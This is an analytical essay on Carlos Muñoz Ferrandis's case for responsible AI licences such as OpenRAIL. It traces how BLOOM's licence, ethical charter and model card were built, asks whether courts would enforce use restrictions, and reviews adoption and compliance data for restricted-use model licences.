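# Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis on licensing as a tool of AI governance

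## Who Muñoz Ferrandis is and what he argues

Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis is a Spanish lawyer who works on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI). He helped write the OpenRAIL licences, which let anyone use an AI model free of charge provided they avoid certain uses. A licence is a legal document in which the owner of a work (the licensor) permits others (the licensees) to use it on stated conditions. Programmers have shared software this way for decades. For example, the short MIT licence lets people do what they like with the code provided they keep the copyright notice. Muñoz Ferrandis argued, mostly between 2022 and 2024, that private documents such as licences can help govern AI alongside the law, and can start doing so before AI laws are in place.

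He came to the subject from open source, meaning software whose code anyone may read, change and share. As a doctoral researcher at the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition in Munich, he studied how open source interacts with technical standards, mainly in telecoms. He also looked at why large companies give away machine-learning tools such as TensorFlow and PyTorch. In an interview from about 2022, Zeta Alpha's *AI and Open Innovation*, he described the practice as a way to win control of a market: "you open, attract, control, and when needed, close." He also doubted that openness leads to responsible use, since somebody could use an unrestricted model to build a digital weapon or an addictive chatbot for children.

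By then he was co-leading the legal and ethical group at BigScience, a volunteer research project he had joined in the summer of 2021. He later became counsel for technology and regulatory affairs at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. He led the work on responsible AI licensing there, according to a biography from PLI, an American provider of legal training. *Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis*, the AI, Data & Analytics Network's speaker biography for a December 2024 conference, describes him as a former Hugging Face counsel and as co-founder and chief operating officer of the startup Alinia AI.

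Alinia sells controls on what AI systems produce. One of its products detects investment advice, which financial regulators police, so that a bank can stop its AI assistant from giving it. Capital Riesgo reports that the company has raised $7.5 million in seed funding and counts the Santander group among its customers. A filter can block a use that a licence can only forbid, but Muñoz Ferrandis has not said that his move to Alinia reflects a loss of faith in licences. The two tools also suit people in different positions. A bank that runs its own assistant can check every answer, but a developer who has published a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves, usually cannot see how others use them.

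His recent public remarks are about other subjects, such as AI agents in banking, which he discusses in FF News' *Safe and Compliant Deployment of Financial AI Agents at Full Scale* (2026). Searches in English and Spanish turned up no statement of his on licensing from 2025 or 2026. The latest one found is *Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses is Necessary*, a 2024 position paper he co-wrote with McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, and he may have changed his mind since.

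### The problem with BLOOM

The OpenRAIL licences began at BigScience as a way to publish a language model while limiting its misuse. The project brought together more than 1,000 volunteer researchers between May 2021 and July 2022, as Pistilli, Jernite and colleagues (2023) recount in *Stronger Together*, a paper that Muñoz Ferrandis co-wrote. They built BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, trained on text in many languages. They wanted people outside the project, including speakers of those languages, to be able to examine it, which meant publishing the weights. But they also worried about misuse, both by people with bad intentions and by people who misjudged what the model could do.

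An open-source licence would have let BigScience publish BLOOM but not restrict its use. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, does not accept licences that discriminate against a field of endeavour, so a ban on medical use, for example, would disqualify a licence. Muñoz Ferrandis told Analytics India Magazine in 2022 that this had ruled out open source for BLOOM, and that open-source licences don't take account of how a model differs from source code. BigScience could legally have chosen one anyway, but its members would have had to give up any say over how BLOOM was used.

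Muñoz Ferrandis (2023) wrote in *Responsible AI Licenses*, a column for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, that until a few months earlier, developers with these worries had almost no option but to keep their models closed. Closing access would have defeated the purpose of the BigScience project.

*Social Context of LLMs* (Jernite, Talat and colleagues, 2022), which Muñoz Ferrandis also co-wrote, reports that the group's early discussions centred on a middle course, a licence for non-commercial use only. The group dropped the idea because commercial applications were hard to define and because whether money changed hands often had little to do with the risk of harm. The second reason seems right, since a charity that gives out a language model's medical advice for free can hurt people, and a company that sells a spelling checker probably won't.

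So they restricted particular uses for every user. The BLOOM licence, dated 19 May 2022 and reproduced in the public catalogue ScanCode LicenseDB (*BigScience RAIL License v1.0*, 2022), lists thirteen forbidden uses. These include giving medical advice or interpreting medical results, harassing or impersonating others, publishing machine-written text without labelling it as such, and predicting that a person will commit a crime. Lawyers call a restriction of this kind a behavioral-use clause. The restrictions cover the weights and any model built from them, but the accompanying source code stayed under Apache 2.0, an ordinary open-source licence.

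In the preamble, BigScience (2022) named two other documents that shaped the list. One was the project's ethical charter, which sets out the values that should guide its work, such as openness and responsibility, but is not enforceable by itself. The other was the model card, a document published with a model that states its intended uses, test results and limitations. To write BLOOM's card, the group had to work through likely misuses and uses beyond the model's abilities, which helped it decide what to prohibit.

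After BLOOM's release, people kept asking whether it was open. It was, in the sense that anyone could obtain it and pass it on, but the label "RAIL", for Responsible AI License, did not convey this. In August 2022, Muñoz Ferrandis and three co-authors proposed a naming scheme in the RAIL Initiative's *From RAIL to Open RAIL*. The initiative was founded in 2019 to promote such licences. Under the scheme, a RAIL is any licence for AI models, code, data or applications that contains behavioral-use clauses and a flow-down clause, which requires anyone who passes the material on to impose at least the same restrictions. Meta's licence for its language model OPT-175 could count as a RAIL, although it allowed only research. An OpenRAIL is a RAIL that otherwise allows free access, use, modification and redistribution, including for profit.

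The RAIL Initiative gives the example of a company that adapts an OpenRAIL model into a chatbot and sells it. The company may use its own commercial licence, but that licence must include the original use restrictions. The Initiative also concedes, in capital letters, that OpenRAIL licences are not open-source licences.

In the same month, BigScience published a version for any AI model, the OpenRAIL-M (the M stands for "model"). Stability AI also released its image generator, Stable Diffusion, that month under an adaptation of the BLOOM licence.

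### The earlier proposal, and what he added

Contractor, McDuff and colleagues had already made much of this argument in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*, posted in 2020 and published in 2022. They argued that companies and institutes had produced dozens of ethical guidelines for AI that nobody could enforce. Legislation was enforceable but slow, and the people writing it often had no experience of computer science. Licences rest on existing intellectual property law, so developers can use them now. Contractor and colleagues presented licensing as a complement to legislation, not a replacement.

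They also showed how to draft the clauses. From the Montreal Declaration, a set of ethical principles for AI, they took a statement against using AI to imitate a person's appearance or voice in order to damage their reputation, and turned it into a promise by the licensee not to do so. They based other clauses on FactSheets, IBM's format for documenting AI systems, which is similar to a model card. One FactSheet described a weather model that was trained on data from the northeastern United States and forecast very poorly elsewhere, so they wrote a clause that forbids using it to predict the weather outside that region. Another described an image-captioning model that performed badly in low light and always produced some answer, even for objects absent from its training data. They drafted a ban on using it to identify things for visually impaired people, whom a wrong description could endanger.

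Their sample licence was also free of charge and required anyone who redistributed the software to include the full terms.

He worked with Contractor and other members of the RAIL Initiative to turn the sample into an open variant for model weights. Weights raise questions that ordinary software does not, since a developer can train a second model to imitate BLOOM's outputs without copying any of its weights. The BLOOM licence counts that second model as a derivative, so the restrictions apply to it too. Under the open variant, people who pass on a model can choose their own terms for everything except the restricted uses.

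Muñoz Ferrandis also tried to explain why licences might work even where nobody sues. Contractor and colleagues had mentioned norm-building as one purpose of licensing, and he used an analogy with software to describe how it happens. A developer who picks the GPL, a licence that obliges people to share their modified versions on the same terms, is telling the public that those who take from the community should give back. He argued that most people in the industry understand that message, whatever the precise legal wording. In his 2023 column, he offered what he admitted was a caricature of the message sent by releasing a powerful model under an open-source licence: "Do whatever you want with it, I don't care?" On this view, a behavioral-use clause can create what lawyers and political scientists call a soft norm, a shared expectation that people follow without a court or regulator compelling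 them.

Muñoz Ferrandis also tied licences more closely to other governance instruments. Contractor and colleagues had drawn clauses from ethical principles and technical documentation. In his work with BigScience and Hugging Face, the licence, the charter and the model card were meant to work together. The European Union's AI Act, then a draft, was a further source of restrictions.

### Four claims

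His thesis is easier to judge in pieces, because the pieces could turn out differently. It comes to roughly this:

1. Developers can use licences before legislatures have passed any laws.
2. A licence can reflect the abilities and limits of one particular model.
3. Restrictions that pass from user to user will spread as norms.
4. Licences complement regulation.

In a joint statement to Analytics India Magazine in 2022, Muñoz Ferrandis and Giada Pistilli, the principal ethicist at Hugging Face, said that AI needed governance tools "now, not in 3-4 years' time." That October he told a panel, transcribed in the Open Source Initiative's *How can the society as a whole maintain control of AI systems?*, that regulation was about three years away. The dates support him in the narrow sense that BigScience had a licence in force while the AI Act was still under negotiation. But this claim about timing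 is the least ambitious of the four, since a tool can be available early and do very little, and any advantage from being early shrinks as laws come into effect.

The idea of fitting restrictions to a model runs through all his writing on the subject. In *Responsible AI licenses*, an article for the OECD, Muñoz Ferrandis wrote that the restrictions come from the licensor's concerns about what a system can and cannot do. The weather clause shows that this is possible, but it is less clear whether the OpenRAIL licences do it. Most of BLOOM's thirteen restrictions, such as those on breaking the law, exploiting minors and harassing people, would suit any text generator. Three months later BigScience offered nearly the same list for every kind of model, and the RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* reports that this took no critical modifications, so the list can't owe much to BLOOM's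 own limits. Stability AI did change it for Stable Diffusion, dropping the clauses on labelling machine-made content and on impersonation, but it's hard to see why impersonation should be less of a worry with an image generator.

There is also a case for standardizing licences. Contractor and colleagues had warned that heavily customised licences would confuse users and leave them needing lawyers. The title of the 2024 position paper by McDuff and colleagues, including Muñoz Ferrandis, calls standardized clauses necessary for the adoption of these licences. A developer could still tailor a licence by choosing from a fixed set of clauses, but the more uniform the clauses become, the less specific each licence can be to one model.

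Muñoz Ferrandis made his boldest claim in his May 2023 column, where he predicted that the restrictions "will become a well-established community norm" in the long run. His paper with Pistilli and colleagues, published the next month, has almost the same sentence but says only that the restrictions aim to become one. He expected the norm to develop because everyone who redistributes a model must repeat the restrictions and becomes a licensor, able to object to misuse by the next user. He called the result decentralized control, and added that licensors can enforce the restrictions but don't have to. But people may not notice the restrictions. At the October 2022 panel Kat Walsh, general counsel of Creative Commons, said that she had once thought copyright licences could build norms but had grown sceptical, in part because many of the people concerned have never read one. Testing the claim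 would take evidence of whether people keep the restrictions when they pass a model on and whether they avoid the forbidden uses.

He never offered licences as a substitute for law. At the same panel, he asked himself whether they were a silver bullet and answered "No, of course not." He accepted that a licensor cannot control every later use of a model or every product built on it, but said that deterring even some of the misuse would count as a success. He and Pistilli told the magazine that licences and regulation were "complementary", which could mean that licences fill the gap until a law takes effect, cover uses that the law leaves alone, or repeat legal prohibitions in a form that developers are more likely to read. At BigScience, Jernite and colleagues also hoped that the licence would help to inform future regulation. A licence that does one of these things well may not do the others.

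## How an ethical charter, a model card and a licence work together

BigScience released BLOOM with an ethical charter, a model card and a licence. In *Stronger Together*, Pistilli and colleagues turned that combination into a general framework for governing AI. The charter sets out how people ought to use a technology, the licence sets out how they are legally obliged to use it, and the model card explains how they can use it, given its strengths and weaknesses.

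A company that trains an image generator on artists' work without asking them may be complying with US copyright law, which permits some copying as fair use, but many artists would still consider the practice wrong. Whether a language model violates the privacy of people in its training data depends on how readily it memorises and repeats particular documents, which has to be tested. Pistilli and colleagues therefore distinguish ethical compliance with a project's values, legal compliance with laws and contracts, and technical compliance with engineering standards. They considered technical compliance underdeveloped because in 2023 there were virtually no requirements to document AI systems.

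A diagram in the paper shows how they expect the documents to influence one another:

- The charter's values guide both the drafters of the licence, who decide which uses to allow, and the writers of the model card, who decide which abilities and failures to report.
- The model card's account of how the model behaves helps licensors and legislators decide which harms to address.
- Legislation specifies some of the information that developers must report, for example in a model card.

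Pistilli and colleagues argue that the licence and the documentation can lead a project to revise its values, although no line in the diagram leads back to the charter. Their example is reproducibility, one of BigScience's values. The licence supports it by letting anyone study and reuse the model, and the model card does so by listing the equipment needed to repeat the training. Writing that list also helps a project check whether the value is achievable. BLOOM's card lists 384 high-end AI chips in a French public supercomputer. Few outsiders could get access to that much hardware, so a project in this position might decide to promise only that others can repeat its experiments on the finished model.

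That last step is an inference, since the paper gives no example of BigScience changing a value because of something in the model card. The charter does allow for changes. It separates intrinsic values, which BigScience holds for their own sake, from extrinsic values, which are means to the intrinsic ones. Openness, for example, is intrinsic, and accessibility is a means to it. BigScience regarded the extrinsic values as substitutable, so it could revise those most easily.

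### From BLOOM's charter to its licence

In the charter, BigScience promised to release its language model, BLOOM, openly while considering the risks of its use. Pistilli and colleagues trace two parts of the licence to the charter's values. They link the sharing terms, which give everyone a permanent, worldwide, royalty-free right to copy, modify and distribute BLOOM, to accessibility and, through it, to openness. They trace the list of thirteen forbidden uses to responsibility.

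The model card covered the technical side. It contained a warning that BLOOM "outputs content that appears factual but may not be correct" and listed all high-stakes settings as out of scope, including biomedicine, law and finance. It also listed misuses such as spam, harassment and disinformation.

Pistilli and colleagues don't match individual restrictions to specific values or limitations. BigScience wrote in the licence's preamble that the model cards were the basis of "some" restrictions, but didn't specify which. *BigScience BLOOM Responsible AI License (RAIL) 1.0*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, adds only that the project restricted uses because of either the model's technical limitations or ethical and legal concerns. The matches that follow are therefore inferences from the documents.

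The licence's ban on giving medical advice and interpreting medical results is the easiest restriction to trace to the other two documents. The model card lists biomedical uses as out of scope, and a model that makes false statements sound factual could easily mislead a patient. The charter's value of responsibility would explain why BigScience turned the card's warning into a prohibition.

The ban on publishing machine-written text without a label fits a different entry in the card, which describes BLOOM's output as hardly distinguishable from human writing, so the danger comes from something the model does well. The charter also lists transparency as a value, but BigScience used that word for openness about its own research, not for labelling the model's output.

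The labelling clause also applied to a use that BigScience probably hadn't considered. In *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a thread that the user yjernite opened for BigScience, a researcher objected that the clause threatened work on linguistic steganography. This technique hides a message in ordinary-looking text so that censors don't notice it, and labelling the text as machine-generated would defeat the purpose. BigScience replied that it would discuss the objection with its members. A complaint like this could lead a project to look again at its values, because it raises the question of whether responsible use includes helping people evade censorship.

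Other restrictions draw more on legislation. One forbids exploiting a group's vulnerabilities, such as age, to distort its members' behaviour in a harmful way. It probably comes from the draft AI Act, since Jernite and colleagues list the Act's article on prohibited practices among their sources, along with scientific evidence and participants' opinions.

BigScience turned only some of the card's warnings into prohibitions. If a bank gave its loan officers BLOOM's summaries of applications and left the decisions to them, it would be ignoring the card, which puts finance out of scope. But it probably wouldn't breach the licence, which forbids fully automated decisions that harm someone's legal rights. The card and the licence also influenced each other. The version of the card that Pistilli and colleagues reprint is about seven weeks newer than the licence and refers readers to it for the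 detailed restrictions.

### Matching the licence to the OECD principles

In an article for the website of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, Muñoz Ferrandis compared the OECD's principles for trustworthy AI with the terms of the BigScience OpenRAIL-M. There is some doubt that he wrote the article, because the OECD's page twice names Danish Contractor as author in the middle of the text. Those lines may be captions for illustrations, however, and the Living Library, which reposted the article's opening, credits Muñoz Ferrandis.

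The article pairs transparency with the ban on unlabelled machine-made content, and accountability with the terms that make users answerable for what they generate and let the licensor restrict a model's use after a violation. These matches are plausible, although labelling doesn't help with explainability, which is part of the same principle as transparency. The match for robustness, security and safety is weaker. The article quotes a passage from that principle about tracing the decisions made during a system's life, but pairs it with the requirement to repeat the use restrictions in later licences, which doesn't create a record of anyone's decisions.

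The comparison shows that the licence is broadly compatible with the principles, though these are general enough that many licences would be. The article also suggests that governments consider RAILs in public procurement.

### Making the documentation travel with the model

In BLOOM's model card, BigScience recommended that anyone who trained the model further publish an updated card, but did not require it. BigCode, a successor project led by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, required this in the licence for StarCoder, its model for writing code. Muñoz Ferrandis co-wrote the licence.

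Under paragraph 5.2(b) of the BigCode OpenRAIL-M, anyone who shares the model must keep its documentation. Anyone who shares a modified version must also add documentation "of the same or better quality" that describes the changes. BigCode explains in its guidance that this means covering the same topics as the original model card with similar accuracy. A company that adapts StarCoder into a coding assistant would have to do this even if customers reached the assistant only through a website, because the licence counts hosting a model as sharing it. It could use a technical specification or another format instead of a model card.

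*Using BigCode Open & Responsible AI License* (2023), another entry in the OECD's catalogue, compares the clause to open-source licences that require anyone passing on code to include a copy of the licence. The framework also has an influence here that the diagram shows only for legislation, because a private contract determines what developers must document.

The standard is relative, however, so if a model's first card is poor, later developers can meet the requirement with poor cards of their own. The requirement may also not reach every later developer. BigCode lets people share a modified model under any licence that includes the use restrictions, but the new licence does not have to repeat the documentation duty. People who share the model must give recipients a copy of the original licence, but it's not obvious whether that binds the next developer to paragraph 5.2(b).

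The clause could help if people followed it, because many model cards lack detail. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) reports a manual check of 500 cards, of which 96% lacked the expected information on bias, risks and limitations and 99% didn't list out-of-scope uses. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) covers 64,116 cards that did have a section on risk, but about 85% of them gave no substantive information about risks.

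Popular models are better documented. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. Of these, 99.6% had a card and 75.2% had safety-specific fields. But many of the safety sections were general disclaimers, such as a warning that the model may generate harmful content, and didn't explain how anyone had tested it. Within this group, the number of downloads didn't predict how thorough the documentation was, and the developer's habits mattered more. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found some discussion of intended use, limitations, risk or misuse in 12 of 18 popular cards.

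*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) gives lower figures, from an automated survey of about 98,000 models. It found documented technical limitations for 16.74% of them and a safety risk assessment for 9.76%. But it found no statement of intended use for any model, even though cards like BLOOM's have a section on it, so the software probably missed a lot.

Even on the more favourable figures, many developers who want to base a licence on a model's known limitations will find that nobody has written them down. No one seems to have measured whether model cards for modified versions of StarCoder are better than those for other models.

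### Testing the framework

Pistilli and colleagues warn of "ethics shopping", in which organisations pick whichever principles suit them. A charter is not enforceable by itself, so they want its values written into a licence.

Chae and colleagues propose a similar combination, with an acceptable use policy (a list of forbidden uses) in place of the charter. They describe a mismatch between these documents at the Chinese company Alibaba, which has published a usage policy for its Qwen models (19.2% of the 500 models they studied) but releases most of those models under Apache 2.0, a licence with no restrictions on use. Neither the model cards nor the licences mention the policy, so many users won't know it exists. Chae and colleagues also argue that a licence of this kind often overrides such a policy. BigScience avoided the problem by writing its restrictions into the licence.

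The link from model card to licence is harder to defend because it holds for only some restrictions. A model that writes code could write ransomware, and BigCode added a ban on generating malware, which BLOOM's licence lacks. But general restrictions, such as the ban on breaking the law, which comes first in both licences, have no such link to the model card.

BigCode reasonably defends general restrictions on the grounds that anyone can retrain an open model for another task, so the original model's limitations are a poor guide to the risks of later versions. Its explanation of the clause on law-breaking is less convincing. BigCode argues that some countries have no laws against some of the restricted uses, while the contract is the same everywhere. That is a good reason to list the uses themselves, but a ban on illegal uses adds nothing where a use is legal.

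Reusing a licence for other models further weakens its link to the model card. According to its preamble, the RAIL Initiative's general version of the BLOOM licence is informed by the card of whichever model it accompanies, but its drafters fixed the restrictions before most of those models existed. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, describe an online generator for customised licences that doesn't involve a model card at any step. A developer chooses the type of licence, then what it covers, then any of 15 optional restrictions. Every licence also contains ten mandatory restrictions, including a ban on use for weaponry or warfare, whatever the model can do.

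Ready-made licence terms save work. One of the four practitioners interviewed for *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024), the preprint of the position paper that Muñoz Ferrandis co-wrote, said that licensing was outside their expertise and would have taken resources they didn't have. But the preprint also makes a good argument for considering the particular model when choosing restrictions. A translation system that gets many words wrong may be fine for amusement but dangerous for medical documents, and a standard list of restrictions could easily miss that.

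BigScience had working groups and a formal process for agreeing on its values. Few developers who release a model will go to that trouble. Pistilli told Analytics India Magazine in 2022 that such tools are "only as effective as the organisations' willingness to abide by their terms", and to update and enforce them.

Pistilli and colleagues illustrate their framework with BigScience, the OpenRAIL licences and the draft AI Act. They do not measure whether the framework reduces harm, and they call for research on how well it works in practice. All four worked at Hugging Face, which funded the paper, and had helped create the licences and documents they described. An independent test might compare misuse of models whose charter, card and licence fit together with misuse of similar models that have only a licence. To run it, researchers would need a way to see what people do with a model after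 downloading it.

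## How use restrictions pass from user to user, and whether they hold

Muñoz Ferrandis expects restrictions on AI models to work mainly as soft norms. In his 2023 column, he called open licences social institutions, meaning that they set the rules by which a community shares its work. A programmer who finds code under the MIT licence or the GPL usually knows the licence's terms without opening the file, because the name has come to stand for them.

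Muñoz Ferrandis thinks the OpenRAIL restrictions can gain the same standing as users keep encountering them. He hoped developers would get used to writing their concerns about a model into its licence, and users would get used to respecting them. He did not want to impose one set of values on everybody.

The comparison with software is weaker than it looks. The MIT licence and the GPL can each be summed up in a sentence, while the BLOOM licence has thirteen prohibitions. Someone who has never read them could guess that harassment is forbidden, but probably not that machine-written text needs a label. It's also fairly easy to check whether a company follows the GPL, because its modified program either comes with source code or doesn't. It's harder to check whether someone has asked a language model to interpret a blood test, because they do so in private.

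### From BLOOM to a commercial chatbot

The flow-down clause is meant to carry the restrictions to people who never dealt with the original developer. The OECD's article on responsible AI licences, whose page names Danish Contractor as author, follows a company that wants to sell a chatbot based on BLOOM:

1. The company downloads BLOOM and becomes a licensee, so the restrictions bind it.
2. It trains the model further to run the chatbot. Under the licence the result is a derivative of BLOOM, and the same restrictions apply.
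3. It sells the chatbot under its own commercial licence, which has to include them.

Suppose a chain of clinics buys the chatbot. The contract will forbid the clinics from using it to interpret patients' test results, even if nobody there has heard of BigScience. If they do it anyway, the company can object, because it is their licensor. If they pass an adapted version to a hospital, they have to impose the restrictions on the hospital too.

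This is the decentralized control that Muñoz Ferrandis had in mind, with each licensor acting "depending on their interest and capacity". Its practical advantage is that a company selling a chatbot knows who its customers are, while BigScience, a volunteer project, could not monitor everyone who downloaded BLOOM.

But the company may have little interest in acting. Suing a paying customer is expensive, and the person harmed will often be someone outside both contracts, such as a patient. The restrictions also depend on every user passing them on. If one person uploads the adapted model without them, the people who download that copy may never learn they exist.

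### Whether a court would enforce the restrictions

Licensors can rely on copyright or contract to enforce use restrictions. Copyright would be much stronger, because it holds against anyone who copies the work, while a contract binds only those who agreed to it.

Henderson and Lemley (2024) argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that model weights probably have no copyright in the United States. Copyright protects what a human author creates. Developers choose the data and the training method, but an automated process sets the billions of numbers that make up the model. The US Copyright Office compares prompting an image generator to instructing a commissioned artist, which doesn't make the customer the author of the picture. Henderson and Lemley think the same reasoning could apply to training. The law also excludes processes and methods of operation,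 and weights are in effect a procedure for turning an input into an output.

Henderson and Lemley distinguish model weights from compiled software, which courts protect even though it is also a string of numbers that nobody typed. They argue that a compiler translates code that a programmer wrote, whereas weights have no such original. They also doubt that a developer could claim the weights as a compilation of the training data, since AI companies mostly don't own the data, and gathering whatever is available on the internet takes too little creativity. Copyright may well cover the software that runs a model, but users can switch to other software. BigScience couldn't have relied on that copyright anyway, because it released BLOOM's code under Apache 2.0.

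Henderson and Lemley's conclusion is a prediction, because no court had settled the question when they wrote. It mainly concerns US law, although they cite scholars with similar doubts about the EU and Canada. If they are right, the analogy with the GPL is weaker, because open-source licences are backed by copyright. They point to *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), in which a US appeals court held that the terms of such licences can be enforced through copyright.

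The restrictions could still be enforced through contract, but that requires an agreement. Somebody who clicks "accept" on a developer's official download page has probably made one. But Henderson and Lemley report that people regularly re-upload models with the terms changed or missing, and Stable Diffusion was available through a third-party website that showed no terms. People who get a model without being shown any terms haven't agreed to them.

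The flow-down clause partly solves this. BigScience doesn't need a contract with the clinics if the chatbot company has one, since each licensor can enforce the terms against the next user. But if the company had left the restrictions out of that contract, BigScience might have a claim against the company and would probably have none against the clinics.

Even a valid contract may fail in the United States, where federal copyright law can override terms that recreate the control it withholds. Courts disagree about when this happens. One appeals court took a view in 1996 that would let almost any contract survive. Another in 2022 rejected a claim by Genius, a website whose terms forbade copying song lyrics that it didn't own. Henderson and Lemley expect behavioral-use clauses to do better than the terms AI companies use against competitors, such as bans on training a rival model. A ban on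 impersonation, for example, protects people's privacy and has little to do with copying. They still advise developers not to rely heavily on such clauses and would prefer legislatures to prohibit harmful uses directly.

As of late 2024, no developer was known to have sued to enforce responsible-use terms, despite some clear opportunities. The licence for Stable Diffusion appears to prohibit sexual images of real people made without their consent, but many people used the model to make them. The San Francisco City Attorney eventually sued companies that had modified open models for this purpose, but no model developer did. Meta sent takedown notices to people hosting unofficial copies of its Llama model, then gave up as the copies multiplied and recipients contested the notices.

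Unclear wording makes enforcement harder still. In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary* (2023), the lawyer Kyle Mitchell asked whether AI developers wanted to fight abuse or "just not feel bad about enabling it". The BigScience licence forbids using a model "to defame, disparage or otherwise harass others". A harsh restaurant review disparages the restaurant, so a customer who drafts one with BLOOM may have broken the licence. The words "or otherwise harass" suggest that only disparagement amounting to harassment counts, but a cautious company could not be sure. Another lawyer, Kate Downing, criticised such licences in *AI Licensing Can't Balance Open with Responsible* (2023), which Henderson and Lemley list among earlier doubts about whether such terms can be enforced.

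Vague use restrictions are a problem for norms as well as for lawsuits, because people can follow a rule they have never read only if they know roughly what it forbids.

### Deterrence without lawsuits

Muñoz Ferrandis can accept much of this, since his argument doesn't depend on frequent lawsuits. The 2024 position paper by McDuff and colleagues, which he co-signed, argues that the restrictions deter misuse "even without aggressive enforcement". Companies employ lawyers to make sure they comply with the agreements they adopt, including the terms of open-source software. A licensor who won in court could obtain damages or an order requiring the violator to stop using the model.

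This is plausible for a bank or a hospital. Their lawyers are unlikely to approve a forbidden use on the theory that copyright may not cover model weights, especially when another model lacks the restriction. It is much less plausible for an anonymous person making sexual images of a classmate, who has no legal department and little reason to expect a lawsuit. So the licences probably best deter organisations that were already fairly careful. That could still prevent harm, because a careful company may not know that a model is bad at medical questions.

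However, the paper gives no evidence that the deterrence works. *Stronger Together*, a 2023 paper by Muñoz Ferrandis, Pistilli and colleagues, leaves enforcement mechanisms outside its scope. If nobody enforces the terms, company lawyers may also come to treat them as a formality.

### How many models carry the restrictions

The norm he predicted would need many developers to use the licences, and for a while their use grew quickly. McDuff and colleagues found that RAILs covered 1% of licensed models on Hugging Face in September 2022 (209 models), 10% in January 2023 (4,035) and 24.0% in January 2024 (41,700 of 174,163). Only the Apache licence was more common.

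Much of this growth came from a few famous models and the versions built from them. Text-to-image models were the most common kind under a RAIL, because of Stable Diffusion. Many people who adapted Stable Diffusion on Hugging Face kept its type of licence, which suggests that the flow-down clause was having some effect there. Measured by downloads, RAILs came fourth, behind Apache, MIT and Creative Commons.

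In May 2025 McDuff and colleagues published a second count, this time without Muñoz Ferrandis. RAILs now covered 12.1% of almost 650,000 licensed models, and 61.5% had open-source licences. More than a million other models on the site had no licence.

The two counts may not cover quite the same licences. The 2024 paper put Llama 2, which has its own list of forbidden uses, in a separate category with 3,566 models. The 2025 paper does not distinguish between licences named RAIL and others with behavioral-use clauses, so its count may include Llama. But that count is probably mostly RAILs too, since 12.1% of 650,000 is about 79,000, and in June 2025 Hugging Face listed 77,022 models under RAIL labels alone. If the second count is broader than the first, RAILs' share fell even more than the two counts indicate.

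The number of RAIL models nearly doubled between the two counts, while their share halved. McDuff and colleagues describe this as continued adoption, which is true of the number, but if RAIL licensing were becoming a norm across the field, the share should at least have held steady.

Use restrictions also exist outside the RAIL family. As of May 2025, Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Tencent's Hunyuan-large came with them, while Mistral, IBM's Granite, Alibaba's Qwen and Microsoft's Phi were available under open-source licences. Some developers had switched between the two. DeepSeek restricted the uses of its V3 model but released R1 under the MIT licence, and Stable Diffusion went from a restricted licence to an open-source one and back. McDuff and colleagues say developers hesitate like this partly because nobody has standardized the clauses or tested them in court.

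### The case for standard clauses

People can infer a licence's rules from its name, as they do with "MIT", only if licences with similar names have similar contents. In 2024, McDuff and colleagues sorted 77 clauses from widely used licences into 22 kinds. Almost all the licences addressed discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law. Far fewer restricted military uses, and the licence for the Falcon model had a noticeably shorter list of restrictions than the others. One developer they interviewed had avoided modifying an existing licence because people find it difficult to tell "license A and B" apart.

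Different lists of restrictions also cause problems when a developer combines models or code. A developer who builds a product from two models with different RAILs will probably have to follow the stricter set. If part of the product's code is under the GPL, the developer may not be able to use an OpenRAIL at all, because the GPL imposes its own requirements.

One list of use restrictions can't suit every model. A robotics developer told McDuff and colleagues that robots needed terms about physical damage to people and property, which other licences lacked. The paper therefore argues for "standardized customization", in which developers choose from a shared library of clauses with fixed wording. This is a sensible compromise, because a user who has learned what the disinformation clause means can recognise it in the next licence, even if the other clauses differ.

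The online generator built on this idea produced 308 licences in its first 14 months, and about half its users customised their clauses. They added bans on deception and malware most often and bans on activities that risk death or injury least often. The most popular type was a research-only licence, which is not an OpenRAIL because it excludes commercial use. By comparison, tens of thousands of models use ready-made licences, so most developers seem content with restrictions that someone else chose.

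### What happens downstream

A use restriction can fail if a redistributor doesn't copy the clause, if the next user doesn't know about it, or if that user knows about it and ignores it. Nearly all the available data is about whether redistributors copy the clause.

In the largest study, *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) traced licences from AI models to the software that uses them. They searched GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, for Python files containing the names of 9,112 popular models. They kept only projects whose code ran a model and didn't just mention it in a comment, which left about 136,000. Finally, they used a scanner to identify each project's licences and compared these with the model's licence under a set of compatibility rules.

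In 35.5% of the links between a model and a project (128,568 of 362,424), the two licences conflicted. In most of these conflicts, the model had a licence specific to machine learning and the project had a permissive one such as MIT. Only 0.4% of the links from models with machine-learning licences led to projects that also had such licences, whereas 25.3% of the links from models with copyleft licences, such as the GPL, led to copyleft projects.

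These figures are not a very good measure of whether restrictions pass from user to user, though they look very bad for that idea. The machine-learning category contains about 115,000 models, far more than had RAIL labels at the time, and Jewitt and colleagues give no separate figure for RAILs. The result also depends heavily on how one reads these licences. Under two other sets of rules, only 1.1% and 3.2% of the same links had conflicts. Jewitt and colleagues argue, fairly, that those rules miss the restrictions specific to AI licences.

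More basically, it's doubtful that every project that runs BLOOM breaks a flow-down clause by using a permissive licence for its own code. Such a project often contains only a line of code with the model's name, and the user's computer then downloads the weights from Hugging Face, which displays the original licence. In that case, the programmer has published code without passing on the model. BLOOM's own code had a permissive licence too. Jewitt and colleagues also report that 81.5% of projects using proprietary models over the internet have permissive licences, and those programmers have no weights to pass on.

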